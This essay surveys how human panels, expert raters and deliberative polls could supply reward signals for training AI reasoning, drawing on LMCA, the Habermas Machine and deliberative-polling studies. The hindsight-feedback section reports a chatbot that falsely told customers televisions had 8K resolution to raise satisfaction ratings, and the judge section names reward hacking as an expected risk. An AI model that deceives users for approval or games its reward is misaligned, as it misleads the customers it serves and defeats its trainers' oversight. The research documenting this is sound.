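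The experimenters measured error on pairs of critiques of the same position. If the expert rated two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, the judge's error is 0.7 if it prefers the lower-rated one and zero if it gets the order right. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173 in Cooper and colleagues' earlier tests. On one split of the data into training and test items, the judge's error fell from 0.1106 before training to 0.0758 after three passes through 343 rated critiques. In a run of twelve passes through only 262 critiques, it fell to 0.0532. Across five such splits, the three-pass judges closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model from Anthropic.

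Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. One test set contained 58 machine-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The judge rated 29% of them at least 0.9 before training and none of them that high afterward. The trained judge still outperformed the untrained model on reworded critiques, so it hadn't simply memorized the training data's wording, though it could still be relying on some superficial feature that rewording doesn't change.

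This is a good result on a fixed set of critiques, but reinforcement learning would be a much harder test. A judge that overrated 5% of bad critiques would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of overrating none in a sample of 58, so this result doesn't rule out over-optimization. The experimenters expect that problem, which they call reward hacking, to be a major challenge, and they name training a model against the judge as the next step. LMCA is also only a partial substitute for deliberated verdicts, since more than half of its arguments have just one rating.

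Untrained judges are improving too. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into a score from 0, for random guessing, to 100. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, a consistency test 20%, and questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice, the other 20%. The consistency test checks, for example, that a model doesn't consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6, and models released since may have passed it.

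Even a perfect judge could expect to score only about 91, because human ratings are noisy. For LMCA alone, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling on that score is 85, and Cooper and colleagues tentatively expect models to start approaching it around August 2027. Developers could then score new critiques cheaply and about as reliably as these experts do, but the scores would reproduce any mistakes the experts share.

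### Training on a group's approval

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, used most of these steps to help people find political agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues designed it to write statements that a divided group would endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

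Typically, five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce a revised set. They vote again, and the whole round takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which would also matter to a developer whose model keeps producing almost the same essay. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, reports that 2,110 people supplied the training data.

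In 75 groups, an additional member acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. They also preferred revised statements to first drafts about two-thirds of the time. People might have preferred the revisions only because they had worked on them, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but some of the revisions ignored them. Participants preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

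The groups also became less divided. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average over a session. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of experiments. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change.

The system was rewarded for statements that people endorsed, whether or not they were well reasoned. It did not check facts, so ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement that everyone liked. Participants heard no experts, even in the version that Tessler and colleagues modelled on a citizens' assembly. Their 15 minutes was also much closer to a snap judgment than to a two-day panel.

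The voting rule also affects whose approval counts. Work on an earlier version of the system compared a rule that weighs everyone equally with one that considers only the most dissatisfied member. If half a panel gives a score of 2 and half gives an 8, the first rule produces a 5 and the second a 2. The Habermas Machine's first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share of the group, and the weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

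*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that rewarding endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. It suggests combining opinions in stages, for example by finding common ground at 100 tables of ten people and then merging the tables' statements. People could check each stage, but they can't easily tell whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions includes some the machine made up.

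*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports a more basic objection from the critic Volpe. In Volpe's reading, Habermas never argued that deliberation should aim at consensus, and optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation. The objection is even stronger against scoring philosophy this way, because a model that learns to write what a whole panel can accept will avoid a sharp argument that splits the panel, even if the argument is sound. LMCA's scales reduce this problem because they have raters judge how far a critique refutes its target, whether or not they like its conclusion.

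*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, however fast the machine works. This would make panels much cheaper to run, but the verdict would be a prediction of what people would conclude, and a developer would still need real panels to check it.

### Training on approval after the outcome

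Liang and colleagues kept the evaluation short but delayed it until the rater knew the outcome. They simulated customers who ask a chatbot for advice about products whose features only the chatbot can see. A customer might want an 8K television, for example. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell.

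Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens after the customer's decision and the rater sees the result before giving a verdict. Llama-3.1-70B simulated these outcomes and also played the customers and raters during training, so the chatbots learned from simulated human verdicts. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained with each method, and scored the benefit as −1 if a purchase failed the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's.

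| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for the two chatbots, although one left people much worse off. Later approval was a far better guide in this case, but the customers had a clear requirement and the simulation could check whether the product met it.

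The delay works because the outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's description. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so raising the customer's hopes no longer improves the rating. Even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward exaggeration, provided it ignores what the chatbot said. A panel on the ethics of eating pigs has no such outcome to wait for. Its organizer could still copy part of this method by choosing the briefing and the experts before the AI writes its essay, and could also ask the panel to score the essay again a month later. If the score falls, the essay probably benefited from a good first impression. If it stays the same, the essay may be sound, or the panel may still have missed the right objection.

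## What does structured public deliberation do to people's opinions?

Only six people, all specialists, rated LMCA's critiques, so their ratings can't show what discussion does to people in general. Political scientists have run much larger experiments with ordinary citizens, and the best known are deliberative polls. Participants usually learn a good deal and change their minds on many questions. In one large American poll, though, most of the change in policy views had disappeared ten months later.

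### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, came up with the method in 1988, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* An ordinary poll records what people think about an issue, even if they have barely thought about it. Fishkin wanted to know what they would think if they had time, good information and people to argue with. A full deliberative poll goes as follows:

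1. The organizers draw a random sample of the public and survey it.
2. They invite the people in the sample to a weekend event and give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee with opposing views checks the briefing beforehand.
3. At the event, they assign participants at random to small groups. Trained moderators bring up the arguments on each side and keep their own views to themselves.
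4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with each other.
5. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without any briefing or discussion.

Participants don't have to agree on anything. Citizens' assemblies, by contrast, usually end in a joint recommendation. Private questionnaires also make it easier for someone to disagree with the rest of the group.

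### Crime in Manchester

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) report that interviewers surveyed 869 people, then offered them a free weekend at a good hotel, £50 and the chance to question politicians on television. The 301 who came spent five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and members of parliament.

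Participants learned a lot about the topic. The share who knew Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Their scores on general questions about British politics stayed flat, so they hadn't simply become better at answering questionnaires.

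Average opinion shifted significantly on 35 of 52 questions. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, and support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty hardly moved (3.80 before, 3.79 after), yet 42% of participants gave a different answer afterward. If the death penalty answers had been scores for an essay, a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the weekend had not changed people's scores.

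Some of that movement was probably noise, because people often answer the same survey question differently on two occasions. A control group would have shown how much, but the Manchester poll didn't have one. Luskin and colleagues reply that nothing obvious in the news would explain the shifts, and that in a later American poll with two control groups, most of the significant changes survived the comparison.

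They also tried to show that learning drove the changes. On four of five sets of issues, participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved roughly 7 to 10% of the scale further in the direction of the overall shift than those who answered none correctly. The views of a participant's small group mattered less, since being in the group with the highest starting average rather than the lowest would have shifted someone's opinion by about 4% of the scale.

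Luskin and colleagues used what people knew at the end rather than how much they had learned. They did this because a well-informed person who answered all seven test questions correctly the first time couldn't improve their score, however much they learned. This is a weakness, though, because people who know more may also be more used to following arguments. The result fits the view that learning changed people's minds, but doesn't establish it.

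### America in One Room

America in One Room, unlike Manchester, had a control group. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 844 people who answered essentially the same questions over the same period but stayed at home.

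Everyone rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). On 26 of the proposals, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans started at the other, and most members of each party leaned toward their party's end. The table gives average ratings for five of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
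|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

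Compared with the control group, the parties came significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, counting the trade agreement, which both ended up favoring. Sometimes they came closer by moving in the same direction. Both became more opposed to the bond for newborns, but Democrats moved much further, and their support fell from 62% to 21%. On the Green New Deal, the parties ended up slightly further apart. They also came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply at the start.

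The people who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement was inevitable, because someone who first answers 10 can only stay there or come down. But the same limit applied to the control group, and the effect remained significant on all 26 proposals after Fishkin and colleagues accounted for the control group's movement.

The weekend also made people feel warmer toward the other party. On a scale from cold to warm, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

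### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020 and reported the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarizing proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Once the researchers accounted for the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

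About a year after the weekend, participants differed significantly from the controls in their voting intentions and actual voting behavior. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater engagement with politics, which lasted longer than the policy views did.

They don't think that the return to earlier views matters for public consultation. People forget what they heard, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear new arguments that may be one-sided, so a government that wants advice should use what people thought while the arguments were fresh. This is reasonable, but forgetting also makes it harder to interpret a panel's later change of mind. If a panel lowers its score for the pig essay ten months later, the panellists may only have forgotten the briefing. An organizer could check by having them reread it before they score the essay again.

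The problem is worse on the constitutive reading, where the right answer is whatever people would endorse after suitable reflection. The same people endorsed one set of policies in September but had moved back toward their old views by July. The September views have the better claim to being the right answer, because people formed them with more information and after hearing more objections, but a model trained on them would often disagree with what those people believed in July.

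### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one panellist ranks three essays A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two panellists prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever essay the organizer picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

This can't happen with an odd number of voters if their preferences are single-peaked. That means the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, someone who thinks five years is the right prison sentence for a crime will normally prefer six years to seven and four years to three.

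In *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues used data from deliberative polls and found that deliberation brings people's preferences closer to single-peakedness. The effect was stronger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. It wasn't just a result of people agreeing more about the answer. After deliberating, people can still want different things but have a clearer shared idea of what they disagree about.

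This would help a panel rank essays, but perhaps by their positions rather than by how well they are argued. After two days on the ethics of eating pigs, panellists might well place the essays on a scale according to how much weight each gives to the pig's interests. Majority voting would then produce a coherent ranking of the essays' positions, in which the best-argued essay could come last.

### Public deliberations about AI

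Technology companies have used the method to consult people about their own products. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a multinational poll on AI chatbots that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held. A later forum covered how AI agents should personalize what they do for users and how the two should interact, as Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* mentions. Agents are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by making bookings or transferring money. Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal then took part in an industry-wide forum on agents, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, announced a 2026 round with more companies and a wider range of topics.

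In another poll in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Both this poll and America in One Room had control groups, but the Colorado sample was much smaller. With 52 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a large shift would stand out from sampling error.

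These forums asked people how AI should behave and how governments should regulate it. A company could use the answers to decide, for example, how much an agent should do without asking. That is a sensible use of a broad panel, because the people affected deserve a say whether or not they are good at judging arguments. Scoring an AI's philosophical reasoning does require skill at judging arguments, which the forums weren't designed to test.

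### Which part does the work?

Luskin and colleagues describe the Manchester event as "one grand treatment" that included the briefing, the small groups, the experts and the conversations in the bar. The treatment began weeks before the event, when people who had agreed to come started paying more attention to news about crime. A developer would like to know which parts are necessary, since posting a briefing costs far less than holding a meeting.

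A deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, separated the effect of formal discussion from some of the other influences on participants' opinions (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). Half the participants discussed whether nearby towns should share revenue and then whether to expand the airport, while the other half took the topics in reverse order. Halfway through, everyone had received the invitation and the briefing and had chatted with other participants, but only half had formally discussed revenue sharing. Any difference between the two halves in their opinions on revenue sharing at that point should therefore come mostly from the formal sessions.

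J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, attributes most of the change on revenue sharing to the formal sessions in its summary *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. The effect on the airport was smaller, probably because people had already discussed this prominent local issue. Only 133 people took part, so each half had fewer than 70. The comparison also tested the formal sessions as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of what participants told each other from the effect of what they heard from experts.

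Fishkin and colleagues cite a later experiment by Sandefur and colleagues that, like the New Haven poll, found little or no opinion change among people who received only information. They also warn that partisans sometimes hold their views more firmly after reading facts they dislike. If the same holds for essays, a briefing alone would be a poor substitute for a panel, at least on questions that panellists haven't thought about much. Most people, including those who regularly eat pork, probably haven't thought much about whether it is wrong to eat a pig that would not otherwise have lived.

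The effect of being selected and watched is harder to isolate. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who concluded in 1990 that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify a judgment or expect it to affect someone. In Dallas, participants had to give reasons to strangers, reporters were interested in the event, and each person was one of about 13 in a group instead of one of millions in an election. The controls had none of this, so some of the difference between participants and controls may come from feeling that one's opinion counts. In New Haven, both halves had been through the same selection, so comparing them excludes the effect of selection but doesn't measure it.

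This gives developers a reason not to assume that a panel will judge as carefully once scoring becomes routine. Twelve people who know their verdict will shape a widely used AI have good reason to concentrate, but they may find it harder by their fortieth essay.

### Objections to the method

Before anyone deliberates, organizers choose the proposals, the experts and the committee that checks the briefing. For a later event about reforming American democracy, Fishkin and his colleagues had a group of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the list of proposals. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* remarks that political scientists are hardly the final authority on the subject. Participants can reject any proposal on the list, but they can't easily add one that is missing.

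Fishkin tries to guard against manipulation by building in balance at every stage. In Dallas, experts with opposing views checked the briefing, and neutral fact-checkers answered the groups' questions. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These precautions make crude manipulation unlikely, but participants can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. Opinion on immigration moved markedly towards sympathy for immigrants and refugees, perhaps because the arguments on that side were better or because the materials leaned slightly that way. Opinion on the economy moved to the right, which makes a general liberal bias less likely, but the materials could still have leaned different ways on different topics.

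Luskin and colleagues also point to eight regional polls on electricity in the United States, which had different participants, largely different experts and broadly the same results. A few persuasive speakers are therefore unlikely to explain the changes. The polls could still share a bias, and electric utilities sponsored all eight.

Most people invited to a deliberative poll also stay at home. In Manchester, 35% of those interviewed came, and in New Haven only 13%. The Manchester participants closely resembled the people who stayed away, with significant differences on only 14 of 102 questions, most of them small. They did start out somewhat better informed, and Luskin and colleagues note that this would make any gain in knowledge look smaller. But a questionnaire about crime can't measure how willing someone is to spend a weekend hearing other people's arguments. If the people who stayed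 at home are also harder to persuade, a deliberative poll exaggerates how much the public's opinions would change.

Even a perfectly balanced poll with full attendance would show only that opinions had changed, and they could have changed for the worse. Luskin and colleagues claim only that participants end up looking more like ideal citizens, and they concede that still more information might reverse the change in opinion. Fishkin and colleagues say they aim to find out what the public wants once it has considered the matter, unlike theorists who favor such panels because they expect them to reach better answers. On the evidential reading, a panel's verdict matters because it is more likely to be right, and changed opinions are weak evidence that it is. Testing whether groups that deliberate reach better answers requires separate experiments on questions whose answers are known.

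Fishkin is also an author of every study of the method's effects described here. He has directed or advised all the deliberative polls so far, and fees for use of the trademarked name support the research. The trademark allows him to insist on proper sampling and balance, and the published results include unwelcome ones, such as the fading of policy views. Still, studies by independent teams would strengthen the evidence.

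### From policies to essays

A developer could borrow much of the procedure, especially the control groups, for a panel that scores essays. Cooper's second look at her LMCA ratings had much of the same effect as a discussion, so a panel's meetings may add less than they seem to. To measure what discussion adds, an organizer could have a second set of people score the same essays twice, a few days apart, without meeting. The organizer could also follow the New Haven design by having half the panels discuss one essay first and half another, with everyone scoring both essays at the midpoint.

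Deliberative polls rely on hundreds of people to detect fairly small shifts in opinion. In Manchester, average support for harsher punishment fell by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual opinions varied so much that the average of twelve randomly chosen participants would typically have differed from the whole group's average by about 0.05. Two panels of twelve could therefore give the same essay noticeably different scores merely because they had different members.

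The polls also measured people's views on issues rather than their judgments of the quality of arguments. A deliberative poll about pigs would ask whether it is wrong to eat an animal that would not otherwise have lived. If average agreement rose from 4 to 6 over the weekend, the developer would learn something about people's values, but not whether an essay in defence of eating pigs is well argued. A panellist who had just turned against eating pork might even mark the essay down for its conclusion. LMCA's scales would make a better questionnaire, but so far only a few specialists have used them in discussion.

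The knowledge gains may carry over more directly. The pig essay makes factual claims about how farmed animals live, and people who had read a good briefing and questioned an animal scientist would be better able to catch a false one. The Manchester participants learned how many people Britain imprisons, which gave some of them a reason to reconsider. But a panel can't use facts of that kind to determine whether a pig that never existed would have lost anything.

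## Do deliberating groups reach better answers, or only firmer ones?

Psychologists have tested whether discussion improves people's answers by giving groups questions with known answers. Discussion often helps, especially when one person can prove the answer to the others. Philosophical arguments rarely offer such clear proof, and some groups that discuss contested questions only become more extreme.

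### Problems with a provable answer

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this puzzle to Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who solved it and could explain why rose from 22% alone to 63% after discussion. All 11 groups in which someone had already solved it adopted the right answer, even though in five of them one person had to win over everyone else. Three more groups found the answer although no member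 had done so alone. The analysis leaves out a group that knew the expected answer but rejected it, arguing that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", and it produces the right answer far more often than voting does. Suppose each of five people has a 22% chance of solving a puzzle alone. A majority will solve it in only about 7% of such groups, but at least one person will in about 71%. If that person can convince the others, the whole group gets it right.

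The person who was right might have persuaded the others by sounding sure. To rule this out, Trouche and colleagues gave the puzzle to 215 people online, then showed each of them a short written argument against their answer. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, and those who had felt surest were no less likely to switch. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle changed their minds. When the experimenters altered the puzzle so that its answer could not be determined, the same arguments misled only one person in 26, which shows that people were responding to the logic rather than the phrasing.

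In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier also found that a surprising but correct answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it. It spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

### When the listeners can't tell

A group member with the correct answer can persuade the others only under certain conditions, which the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986. The others must know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

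In a study of ten-year-olds by Trouche and colleagues, groups often failed to adopt a member's correct answer to one arithmetic problem. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children said €10, apparently because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel the first gain. Of the 13 groups with a member who had worked out the right answer, only eight adopted it, compared with 14 out of 15 such groups on two other arithmetic problems. Children who had solved the stamp problem may have been unable to explain what was wrong with the other answer, and groups often went with the most confident child.

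Listeners may also lack the concepts they need, or experts may disagree. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work on probability problems whose standard answers specialists had long disputed. Ordinary participants there found arguments for those answers no more convincing than arguments against them.

Much of philosophy is like this, but not all. If one panellist notices that the second premise of the argument about Bertie's marriage already contains a moral claim, the others can reread the premise and check. They can't check in the same way whether it matters that a pig that never existed would have lost nothing, because someone can understand that objection perfectly and still think it carries little weight. Discussion should therefore be most reliable at exposing invalid steps, misreadings and false claims of fact, and least reliable at deciding how much a valid objection counts. One of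 the LMCA raters' lasting disagreements, over how compelling a comparison was, fits this.

### Averaging small groups

Groups can also improve their answers to questions where nobody can prove the answer. At a 2015 event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, analyzed the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates.

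A second attempt alone can't explain this. On questions the groups hadn't discussed, the average of people's second estimates had only slightly less error than the average of their first, a reduction of under 3%. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first estimates, such as taking the middle one or deferring to the most confident person. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked how they had reached agreement, the students gave their highest rating, 7.7 out of 10, to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". But they also rated following whoever sounded most confident between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question.

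Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed the groups' averages further apart. Combining opinions from different groups therefore worked better than combining several from the same group, reducing error by a further 26% on average. Combining just five estimates made after discussion, each from a different group, gave a more accurate answer than averaging everyone's first estimates.

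A developer with twenty panellists might therefore do better with four separate panels of five than with one panel of twenty, although Navajas and colleagues didn't test groups that large. Averaging works because some groups guess too high and others too low. If every panel overrates an essay for the same reason, averaging their scores won't remove the error.

### Groups that go to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Deliberative Trouble* (2000) that deliberating groups tend to become more extreme in the direction their members already leaned. He called this the law of group polarization. For example, he expected a jury that leans towards punishing a company to award more than its median member first wanted, and possibly at least as much as its harshest member did.

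One cause is that the majority supplies most of the arguments. Suppose ten of twelve panellists start out mildly opposed to eating pork. The panel will probably think of many arguments against it and few in its favor, so the ten mostly hear new reasons for what they already believe. Each of them may respond sensibly to those reasons, but the panel still becomes more certain, having heard little from the other side. Another cause is that people want the group's approval, and may feel safe taking a stronger position when they find that everyone agrees with them.

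Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. If these questions have right answers, the groups from at least one city moved away from them, and possibly both did. The sample is too small to show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the study does show that discussion can make opinions stronger without making them more accurate.

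But a more extreme opinion isn't always worse. Someone who has never thought about a question may choose the middle of the scale because they have no view. If they move to one end after hearing good arguments, they may be closer to what they would think after full consideration. The Colorado groups are worrying because their members heard mostly from people who already agreed with them.

### Why deliberative polls look different

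Luskin, Sood and colleagues (*Deliberative Distortions*, 2022) looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and examined 2,601 cases, each covering one small group's opinions on one issue. They measured polarization as how far a group's average moved toward the end of the scale it started nearer to, counting movement the other way as negative. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1, and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. The table shows this measure and two others.

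| Effect | Measure | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Fall in the spread (standard deviation) of the group's opinions | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the starting views of its male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7–48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

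If people had changed their minds mainly to fit in, all three effects should have been common and clearly positive. Groups did become slightly more uniform, but they moved away from the nearer extreme more often than towards it. They also moved away from their advantaged members' views slightly more often than towards them.

Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the arguments. That is plausible, but the absence of these three patterns doesn't show that the arguments were good or that the groups ended up closer to the truth. Random error in the first survey could also explain some of the movement towards the middle, since a group that looks unusually extreme in one survey will tend to look less extreme in the next.

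The groups' composition probably explains much of the contrast with Colorado. Random assignment puts opposing views into most deliberative-poll groups, and the briefing, experts and moderators bring in arguments that a like-minded group would miss. The Colorado groups also tried to reach a joint decision, which deliberative polls don't ask for. Because the two kinds of event differ in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

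Research by other teams points in the same direction. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) studied a large event on US fiscal policy where organizers randomly assigned people to discussion groups, and found changes that didn't fit Sunstein's law. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to well-reasoned arguments, and cautions that standard measures of polarization may miss how opinions rearrange. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion improves performance when people disagree but have a common incentive.

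Random selection doesn't guarantee disagreement on a small panel. If 10% of people refuse to eat pork, a random panel of twelve has a 28% chance of including none of them. An organizer could reserve places for people on each side. Panels of specialists need the same care, because Sunstein expects larger shifts in groups with a strong shared identity, such as lawyers, Democrats or Republicans. Six philosophers trained in the same tradition might also polarize.

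### Moral questions

People can agree on a moral question without anyone having proved an answer. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments in which people judged how acceptable various actions were, then tried to agree in groups of three. Groups often reached consensus when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and another member was confident in a moderate view. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays" and think they acted as mediators.

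Suppose one panellist hesitantly gives the pig essay a 2, another hesitantly gives it an 8, and a third is sure it deserves a 5. They will probably settle on 5. The third panellist may be confident because she has weighed both sides carefully, or she may simply like compromises. The panel would reach the same verdict either way, so its agreement doesn't show why she was confident. In the Linda puzzle, by contrast, the person with the right answer could usually win the others over without being the most confident.

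Asking a group for a joint answer can also change the answer. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, found that groups gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than individuals did, meaning they were more willing to accept harming someone for a greater overall benefit. Yet discussion didn't change people's individual judgments, so members had apparently gone along with verdicts they didn't necessarily accept.

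The groups were also less stressed than individuals after answering, and discussion reduced distress about breaking moral rules. This may or may not have improved their judgments. Rawls set aside judgments made while upset or frightened, which would favor the calmer group. But distress at harming someone may also be part of how people recognize that it is wrong, in which case a calm group may be overlooking a good reason. The experiment can't settle this, because moral dilemmas have no answer key either.

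This is a reason to train on panellists' private final scores instead of a joint verdict. Otherwise, the reward could make a model more utilitarian merely because panels had to agree. Replacing the people with AIs wouldn't obviously help, since *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift when language models discussed dilemmas in groups.

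### Comparing independent panels

Agreement within a panel is poor evidence that its verdict is right, because argument, conformity and one-sided discussion can all produce agreement. A better test is whether several panels that have no contact with each other reach the same verdict on the same essay.

Small panels will differ somewhat even before they deliberate, because they have different members, so the organizer should compare the gap between them before and after. If the gap shrinks, separate discussions are leading people towards the same verdict. If it grows while each panel becomes more united, the verdict depends heavily on who happened to meet and what they said.

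The panels also need to score a range of essays. Two panels that give every essay a 5 agree perfectly, but a model can't learn anything from their scores. The panels should agree on which essays are better and by roughly how much.

Passing this test shows that the panels' verdicts are repeatable, so a reward model has something stable to learn. If the panels fail, a single panel's verdict is a poor reward, but deliberation may still be useful. In Buenos Aires, discussion made the groups' answers differ more from one another but also made their combined answer more accurate.

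The test's main weakness is that it can't detect an error that all the panels share. On the evidential reading, a panel's score has three parts:

panel's score = quality of the reasoning + shared error + panel's own error

Subtracting one panel's score from another's cancels the deserved score and the error the panels share, so the difference depends only on the panels' own errors. For example, suppose an essay deserves a 7, but everyone marks it down by about 2 points because they dislike its conclusion. Three panels might give it 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, which agree closely but are all about 2 points too low. Averaging four panels would halve the typical size of the panels' own errors but leave the shared error unchanged.

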